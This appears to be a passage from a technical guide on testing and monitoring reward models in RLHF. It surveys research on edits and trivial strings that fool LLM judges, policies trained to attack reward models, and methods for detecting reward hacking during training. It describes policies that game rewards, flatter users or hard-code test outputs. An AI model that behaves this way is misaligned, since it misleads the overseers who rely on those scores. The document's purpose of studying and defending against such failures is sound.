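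The team took "great" responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "good" ones from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It tested the rubrics on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model, using GPT-4.1's preferences as the labels. It also used the rubrics to train a policy. The win rates are against a fixed opponent, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| Responses used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
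|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Comparing great responses mainly improved accuracy on the stronger pairs, as the team had predicted. The team counted ties as errors, which partly explains why accuracy there is still below 50%, and some of the improvement may come from fewer ties rather than better judgement. The refined rubrics also delayed overoptimisation. In longer training runs, policies trained with the original rubrics or with a single comparison peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with varied great pairs did not decline until late in the run.

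The team has some evidence beyond GPT-4.1's preferences. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria curated by experts, the policy's score rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. Strong responses were less useful for a fitted reward model. Adding 5,000 responses from other models to 5,000 from the policy did not make the reward model better at guiding training, although other developers have succeeded with far larger collections.

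## Searching for responses that fool the reward model

Sampling finds failures only as often as the policy produces them. A search can find much rarer ones because it uses the scores to decide what to try next. Suppose a response fools a reward model badly only when it has ten particular features, and each appears independently in a tenth of the policy's responses. Random sampling would take about 10 billion responses to produce one with all ten. If each feature alone raises the score a little, varying one feature at a time and keeping the changes that raise the score would take about 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning also raises the score in small steps, so it can reach failures that are absent from any sample small enough for a developer to audit.

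### Edits with a known effect

The simplest search starts from labelled pairs of responses. The developer changes both responses in a way that shouldn't affect which is better, and checks whether the reward model still ranks them correctly. The old label still applies, so nobody has to judge the pair again.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 edits of this kind to pairs from the first RewardBench. Some follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate the noise in real text, including typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects. One of these edits adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one.

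The team tested seven fitted reward models and three generative ones. Accuracy fell for both types and at every size, often to below the 50% expected from guessing. When the team swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's maths pairs, so that the wrong answers were boxed instead of the right ones, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The fitted model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

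Some of these edits are fairer tests than others. One encodes the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter two places in the alphabet, and a reward model that fails on it may still work well in ordinary use. The results for each edit are therefore more informative than the average across edits.

Ranking accuracy can also miss errors in the scores. If quotation marks add 1 point to good and bad responses alike, the ranking stays the same, but a policy trained on the scores will learn to add quotation marks. Wu's team found edits that barely changed accuracy but moved the scores a lot. A developer should therefore also edit one response at a time and compare the change in its score with the usual spread of scores for that prompt.

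A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass any test that requires an edit to leave the score unchanged. The developer therefore also needs to test edits that should lower the score, such as changing a figure in the final answer or deleting a step that the conclusion depends on. The two kinds of edit are most useful together. If a wrong drug dose lowers the score by 0.3 and bullet points raise it by 0.8, a bulleted answer with the wrong dose will score higher than a plain answer with the right one.

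Wu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in training. For each response $y$ with a human rating $s$, they had a language model write a paraphrase $\tilde y$, and they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. These are the accuracies on original and edited pairs:

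| Pairs | Standard training, original | Standard training, edited | Paraphrase penalty, original | Paraphrase penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and maths | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty used only paraphrases, but it also made the model more robust to other edits. The paper reports that it roughly halved the drop in accuracy on hard chat pairs. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, as did all of the reduction on safety pairs.

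The penalty also seemed to help in best-of-64, where a judge model preferred the resulting responses in up to 59% of comparisons. When the two responses had nearly the same length, the figure was 52 to 58%. Each of those tests had only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the advantage might not be real. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same edits to compare other training methods on reward models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

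### Trivial strings that judges accept

An extreme edit is to remove everything that could deserve credit from a response, and a judge model may still approve what is left. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was discovered by accident, while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received each question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and decided whether the response was correct. In one run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It began writing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and the judge kept approving them.

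The team then submitted ten trivial strings as answers to questions from five datasets. Four were a space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers in various languages. Every approval was an error. These are the approval rates on one dataset of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average over ten strings | Most successful string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
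| Omni-Judge, trained to check answers | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Even the low rates in the last two rows could matter in training. On questions that a policy gets right 1% of the time, it would earn more reward by outputting a string that the reward model approves 4% of the time. Measuring agreement with people on ordinary responses wouldn't reveal this problem, because test sets rarely include a response that is just a colon.

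Zhao and colleagues retrained two judges on 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 new ones. Each new example was the first sentence of a worked solution, labelled as a wrong answer, and none was among the ten test strings. The smaller judge then rejected every string in the dataset above. Its verdicts on 500 ordinary responses agreed with human ones with a kappa of 0.90, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more. The larger judge still accepted a comma as the answer to 5.1% of the questions in another dataset, although the paper describes the retrained judges as immune to all the attacks.

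Having the judge reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote of several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions, so that it only compared the response with the reference answer, helped substantially.

This test takes little effort to run on any scorer. The developer pairs every test prompt with an empty response, a punctuation mark, an opening phrase with nothing after it, and a copy of the prompt, then lists the prompts where one of these scores higher than a genuine answer. These are very clear cases, so nobody has to label them.

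### Every possible one-word answer

When responses are very short, a developer can test every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

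At the extremes, one small model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, gives some sensible scores, such as 4.6 for "LOVE" and −9.5 for "Hitler" and "murderers". But it also gives "pathologist" −9.25 and ranks words for Black people near the bottom. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalued references to several identity groups, perhaps as a side effect of training them to penalise harmful text. Reward models with similar training also ranked the tokens very differently, so a search on one is a poor substitute for a search on another.

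Exhaustive search is practical only for very short responses. A reward model that could score 10,000 responses a second would take 13 seconds to score all 128,000 single tokens, about 19 days for all two-token responses, and more than 6,000 years for all three-token responses. For longer strings, Christian's team searched with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the reward model's gradients to pick token swaps likely to raise the score, tries them and keeps the best. The method needs access to the model's weights, and such methods can produce text that no policy would write, like the sequence Kwa's team found for Starling-7B.

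### Explanations that edits can test

The methods described so far either require someone to guess the flaw or find high-scoring strings without explaining them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose explanations and tests each one by editing responses. Given two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, the explainer suggests features that might explain the difference. Another language model then adds a suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

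One of the paper's examples asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a response that reached v = 24 step by step, and 2.4 to one that only stated v = 4. Both answers are wrong. The explainer suggested that the reward model favoured step-by-step explanations. Adding one to the lower-scoring response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the other lowered its score by 3.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise of 1.3 means the model predicts that people would prefer the version with steps nearly 79% of the time, although its answer is still wrong.

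He and colleagues trained the explainer on explanations by GPT-4o, then trained it to prefer explanations that had passed both edits. On new pairs scored by three reward models, 38 to 48% of its explanations passed, compared with 35 to 38% of those that GPT-4o wrote directly. If irrelevant edits raised and lowered scores equally often, 25% of useless explanations would pass by chance. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and a developer should repeat the edit on many responses before believing the explanation.

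From just 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the team derived six candidate biases:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

Whether these are biases depends on the response. A range of uncertainty is useful if it has some basis, but the paper's example adds "80–90% confidence" to a forecast with nothing to support it. Language models did the editing, filtering and quality checks, so human judges would still need to confirm that the edited responses are no better.

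To correct the biases, the team added these features to the rejected responses in existing preference pairs and trained each reward model further on the modified pairs. On RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses that exploit such weaknesses, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. The targeted data had a larger advantage over ordinary data on a second bias benchmark, where it raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data.

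### Training a policy to attack

A stronger attack trains a policy to find the failures. The difficulty is that the policy needs to know which high-scoring responses are bad, and human judgement is too slow to provide this during training. Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model as a rough guide in their method, Adv-RM. Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the score from the other, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy earns

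$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\[2pt] r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt before the attack, and the constant $C$ ensures that a response scoring below the threshold always earns less than one scoring above it. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 1.5 on the first model and 1.4 on the second earns −12.5, while one that scores 0.3 and −2.5 earns 25.3. So the policy learns to write responses that the second model scores very low and the first scores just above average.

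In a test against a gold reward, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts by the stricter of two criteria. Giving equal weight to the two scores in the method's reward cut this to 16%, and removing the threshold from that reward cut it to zero.

The looser criterion counts an attack as successful if the target scores response A above response B while the gold reward or a judge ranks B higher. Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance. The stricter criterion requires the target to score the attack response above the starting policy's average, while the gold reward scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average gold score. The paper describes this cut-off as the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, but for Gaussian scores it is the bottom 2.5%.

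Bukharin's team then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The team used the looser criterion for success, but replaced the gold reward with judgements from four people or a language model. The people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Synonym swaps, people | Ordinary overoptimisation, people |
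|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

With 50 samples, the human figures of 83% and 79% have margins of error of about 11 points. A true rate of 94% could produce 50 successes out of 50.

The attacks exposed a different weakness in each reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other and transferred only weakly to the Skywork model. The threshold was the average score for the prompt, so these responses didn't have to reach the top of the score range. They are therefore failures of ordinary ranking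 on unusual text, and best-of-N might never return them.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between reward models is a sign of poor quality. They trained two reward models on the same data in different random orders and measured how the size of their disagreement correlated with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses, so disagreement barely predicted quality there. It was −0.70 on the attack's responses, which accounts for about half of the variation. Part of that could reflect the second model's ability to recognise bad responses, because the attack had selected responses that the second model scored low. Disagreement is thus useful for directing a search towards unfamiliar responses, but it is a poor way to grade ordinary ones, which also limits its value as a warning sign during training.

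### Retraining on the failures

The team turned each successful attack into a preference pair, marking the attack response as rejected and an above-average response from the starting policy as chosen. It added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

In training runs judged by language models, policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a standard one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that they took longer to start getting worse. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have seen almost no difference. Two rounds took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. Adding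 many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which the team attributes to similarity among the attacks.

No one labels the new pairs, so the method relies on the attack to produce bad responses. If a fifth of attacks fail, as they did for the 340B model, up to a fifth of the added labels might be wrong. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

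Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tried to cover that blind spot by using information from inside the reward model. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to score highly while escaping detection by a small classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response earned its score honestly. The two took turns improving. In later RLHF training, the team replaced the score $r$ with

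$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

In one test, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploitative ones. At $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its score, and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%. The formula works only for positive scores, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it and so reward the exploit.

These results are for policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

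| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Standard reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor adjusts the scores | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining on known failures removed less than half of the increase in gaming, even when the failures came from the stronger search.

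Beigi and colleagues also found that training on an exploit in one domain increased exploitation in another. Training a Hacker only to game code tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These effects are large, but long training against any reward model might also make a policy worse at defending correct answers. Comparing the Hacker with a policy trained for just as long on honest programming would separate the two explanations.

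Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. A developer should therefore search each domain separately, and expect that an exploit in one could affect the policy's behaviour in others.

### When a search finds nothing

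An exhaustive search that finds nothing shows that there are no failures among the responses it covered. For example, if a search tries every single-token response to a prompt and none outscores a good answer, no single token fools the reward model on that prompt. When a search isn't exhaustive, the strength of the evidence from finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

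Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the reward model has a serious flaw, and $s$ the probability that the search would find one if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

If the probability that some response fools the reward model is $p = 0.8$ before a search, and the search had a 90% chance of finding such a response if one existed, finding none lowers the probability to 29%. If the search had only a 20% chance, finding none lowers it to 76%.

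Weak searches miss flaws that stronger ones find. In the gold-reward experiment, Bukharin's team rewrote responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or satire, and this never fooled the reward model on the test prompts. Adv-RM fooled the same model on all of them, so a developer who had tried only the style rewrites could have reported no failures.

The developer can estimate $s$ by planting flaws. One person trains, say, 20 copies of the reward model, each with a different flaw, such as scoring responses higher when they contain some irrelevant phrase. Someone who doesn't know the flaws then runs the search on each copy. If the search finds 18 of the 20, it is good at finding flaws of that kind, though real flaws may be harder to find. If it finds only 3, then finding nothing in the real reward model is very weak evidence that the model has no such flaws.

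When Adv-RM stopped working on the retrained reward model after two rounds, this showed only that the model resisted the attack it was trained to resist. A fairer test uses a kind of attack that was not used in the retraining, with a different second reward model and a different starting policy. The developer should also train a policy on the reward model's score alone for longer than the planned run, because Adv-RM looks for the responses on which two scorers differ most, and an ordinary policy may go wrong in a different way.

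### Confirming each failure with people

A search counts a response as a failure when the reward model's score conflicts with some other judgement, which may itself be wrong. Adv-RM is likely to produce such false failures, because with $\lambda = 10$ an error in the second model's score counts ten times as much as an equal error in the target's. Its search will therefore collect good responses that the second model scores too low, as well as bad ones that the target scores too high.

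Language-model judges can't settle whether an attack succeeded. For the 70B Nemotron model, Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks and people confirmed 83%. Bukharin's team suggests that the attacks may fool language models too. The language-model judges also had to make the same choice with each pair shown in both orders, so some of the gap may come from inconsistent verdicts.

Three people should compare each suspected failure with an ordinary response to the same prompt, under the same conditions as for labelling clear cases. They may call the two responses equal. The batch should also contain ordinary pairs, so that the judges don't learn to mark down anything odd. The failure is confirmed if most of the judges clearly prefer the ordinary response and the reward model gave it the lower score. For an edit that should make no difference, the judges compare the response before and after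 the edit, and the test counts only if they see no real difference in quality.

The developer should have people check types of failure as well as single examples. If people confirm all 20 examples of one type, probably more than 86% of that type are real failures. Any report should give the share of reported failures that people confirm alongside the attack's success rate, because people may confirm only 300 of the 1,000 failures a search reports.

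Developers should keep some confirmed failures out of retraining to use as test data, preferably dividing them by type rather than at random. If the developer trains on responses with missing punctuation and tests on responses that repeat the prompt, an improvement is evidence of better judgement in general. If both sets contain missing punctuation, the reward model may only have learned to check for full stops.

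## Watching for divergence during training

A developer can run most of the checks described so far before training, but training changes the policy, which then produces responses that nobody has tested. Suppose training moves all of a policy's responses into a set that the starting policy would hit only once in 22,000 attempts. The KL divergence is then ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. An audit of 64 responses from the starting policy to each of 400 prompts covers 25,600 responses, so it would include about one from that set. The reward model could pass this audit and still be almost untested on the responses the trained policy produces.

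RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. The developer can't detect that peak from the reward alone, so they need to track another measurement as well.

### The shape of overoptimisation

Most later work builds on the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, and recorded how the gold reward changed.

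Two simple formulas fitted the results. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for each method and each proxy. The $\alpha$ term describes the early gains, and the $\beta$ term describes how quickly errors in the proxy eat into them. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well.

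The slope of the best-of-N curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the height of the peak, but that is its position.) To convert $d$ into a number of samples, use the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

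| N | KL divergence, nats | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Any N from 16 to about 3,000 gives at least roughly 90% of the best result, so a developer loses little by stopping early. The gold reward doesn't return to its starting level until N reaches about 24 million.

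Estimation errors matter more in reinforcement learning. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a small error in either coefficient moves the peak a long way. With $\alpha = 1$, the peak is at a KL divergence ($d^2$) of 7.4 nats if $\beta = 0.5$ and 20.1 nats if $\beta = 0.4$. A developer who estimates the coefficients from the early part of a run therefore can't rely on them to decide when to stop.

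Larger proxies had lower values of $\beta$, and optimising against them gave better gold rewards. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

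Gao's team couldn't find a simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best achievable result. In their model, the true quality of responses is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a developer has $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence. If a share $p$ of the compared responses is relevant to a new prompt, the gain in quality is at most

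$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 1$ and 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and allowing more than 7.6 nats of KL divergence doesn't raise it. With a million comparisons, the limit is 5.4 standard deviations, reached at 14.5 nats. So a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40% and justifies about twice the KL divergence. These are upper bounds for an ideal method, and a real proxy could become misleading at a much lower KL divergence.

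The team tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\ln M$ explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both forms imply rapidly diminishing returns from extra data.

### What a gold reward leaves untested

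One of Gao's examples shows why results against a gold reward need a second look. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and these are some of the responses that best-of-N selected:

| N | Response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A sentence about a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about potholes damaging vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

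The proxy scores the tornado above the sponge, which is the correct answer to the riddle. The gold reward ranks those two correctly, but it also scores the pothole above the sponge. Measured by the gold reward, best-of-30,000 did better than best-of-10.

Gao and colleagues name this gap between the gold reward and what people want as their main limitation. They also warn that the results might not hold for real labels, because reward models tend to resemble each other more than they resemble people.

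Later work has extended the curves, but still without measuring them against human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, and found the same trend. But they used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning instead of training a policy, and their gold reward was another model. The rise and fall of the curve is therefore well supported, but a developer can't use any of these experiments to locate the peak for human judgement.

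### Scoring the same responses with a stronger reference

Developers can apply the same idea in an ordinary training run by having a stronger judge score a few hundred of the policy's responses at each checkpoint. Using that judge on every response would cost too much. If the proxy's score keeps rising and the stronger judge's score doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, watched for divergence while training a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained the policy against one of two judges, GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). As a reference, a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses against the same rubrics. On the starting policy's responses,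 the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, the team calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps, which is the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 130 of them, the rate is 65%.

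| Training judge and subject | Exploitation rate, start | Exploitation rate, end |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15–21% throughout | |
| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | |

Part of the rise under the weak judge may not be exploitation. Responses vary from one checkpoint to the next, so a judge that makes many errors will wrongly credit some new criteria even if the policy has stopped changing. As real improvements become rarer, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits. The rising training reward is better evidence of exploitation, because random errors at a constant rate wouldn't raise it. The medical policies' scores on the HealthBench benchmark also support the panel. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge,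 the score kept rising until about step 350 and then held steady.

The panel needs checking too. Mahmoud's team compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which the team says is within the range of agreement between human graders. But the strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the same range as the panel, so when the panel rejects something that judge accepted, it is hard to say which is right. The responses the experts graded also came from older GPT-4 models rather than the trained policies, so this comparison can't show whether the panel stayed reliable during training.

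Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the divergence easier to measure by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. Their proxy is an ordinary judge's score, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contains a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. The judge's score without the bonus is the reference. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and its proxy score climbed while the reference score stalled or fell. On a separate HealthBench evaluation, ordinary training had raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

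To validate the reference judge, two of the paper's authors scored responses from 24 randomly chosen training steps, using the judge's rubrics and guidelines. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, about as much as the gap of 0.08 to 0.12 between proxy and reference that the team counted as a sign of hacking. In this experiment the judge's errors don't affect the gap, because the reference score is part of the proxy. If the judge overrates a response by 0.1, both scores rise by 0.1, and the gap still equals half the share of responses with the planted feature. With two separate judges, an error of that size could hide a divergence or create a false one. The average error also doesn't show the most important thing here, whether the judge becomes more generous as training proceeds. To check this, a developer should compare human scores with the reference scores separately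 at early and late checkpoints.

### When proxy and reference share an error

Write the proxy's score as the true quality plus a shared error and an error of its own, and the reference score in the same way:

$$r_{\text{proxy}} - r_{\text{ref}} = (q + s + e_{\text{proxy}}) - (q + s + e_{\text{ref}}) = e_{\text{proxy}} - e_{\text{ref}}.$$

The shared error $s$ cancels, so it can grow without limit and never appear in the gap. Even a more sensitive measure of the gap would not detect it.

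In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the training judge and a panel of three models shared a rubric. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy's response on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

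The rubrics probably contributed to the reversal. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid, so adding material was the easiest way to raise the score. The instructions for judging without a rubric may also have contributed. Judges without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate response. The two ways of judging conflict, but no people compared the two policies, so we don't know how far patients or doctors would agree with either.

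To detect an error that the proxy and reference share, the developer has to vary whatever they have in common. If both use a rubric, some reference judges should work without it. If both learned from the same annotators, other people should judge. Using models from three companies removes only the errors those models don't share.

### How suddenly a policy can change

Regular checks work best when behaviour changes gradually, but it doesn't always. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt explored a range of reinforcement learning environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) and found phase transitions in some of them, as Gao and colleagues report. These are abrupt changes in behaviour that the earlier trend would not have predicted.

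The planted flaws give some idea of how abruptly a language model can change. Wang and colleagues used two signs to date the start of hacking: a gap between proxy and reference, and the planted feature appearing in many of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for these signs, from lenient to strict, and the interval between the earliest and latest resulting dates shows how quickly the behaviour took hold.

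| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Earliest and latest start, step |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct (instruction following) | Particular words | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | A set structure | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478–492 |

In the HealthBench run with self-praise, the policy went about 460 steps without meeting even the most lenient thresholds, then met the strictest within six more. A developer who checked at step 450 would have had little reason to expect this. The team found that policies tended to discover a feature earlier when it had often appeared in good responses at the start of training. Self-praise was associated with poor responses, so ordinary training suppressed it for a while. In the two settings without hacking, the feature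 was rare, and the team suspects that longer training would have uncovered it. Seeing no hacking up to a given step is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will be free of it.

If checks are 100 steps apart, a sudden change goes unnoticed for 50 steps on average and 100 at most. To shorten this delay, developers can run quick checks often, save a checkpoint each time, and run slower checks less often or when a quick one suggests a problem.

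### What each alarm costs and misses

| Alarm | Extra work at each check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Almost none | Whether a change is good or bad, and small changes with large effects |
| Response length | None | Any failure that doesn't change the length |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Scoring by several reward models | Errors that the reward models share |
| Panel of three judges | 900 model calls for 300 prompts | Errors that the panel shares with the proxy |
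| People comparing 400 pairs | About 33 hours, at 5 minutes a pair | Persuasive errors, and defects rarer than about 1 in 130 |

A limit on KL divergence is useful only for an optimisation method whose behaviour is already known. Gao's team found that reinforcement learning reached a far higher divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation or overoptimisation, so a limit set for one method would stop the other at the wrong point. In their runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it acted much like stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can go badly wrong with almost no divergence, as an earlier section explained.

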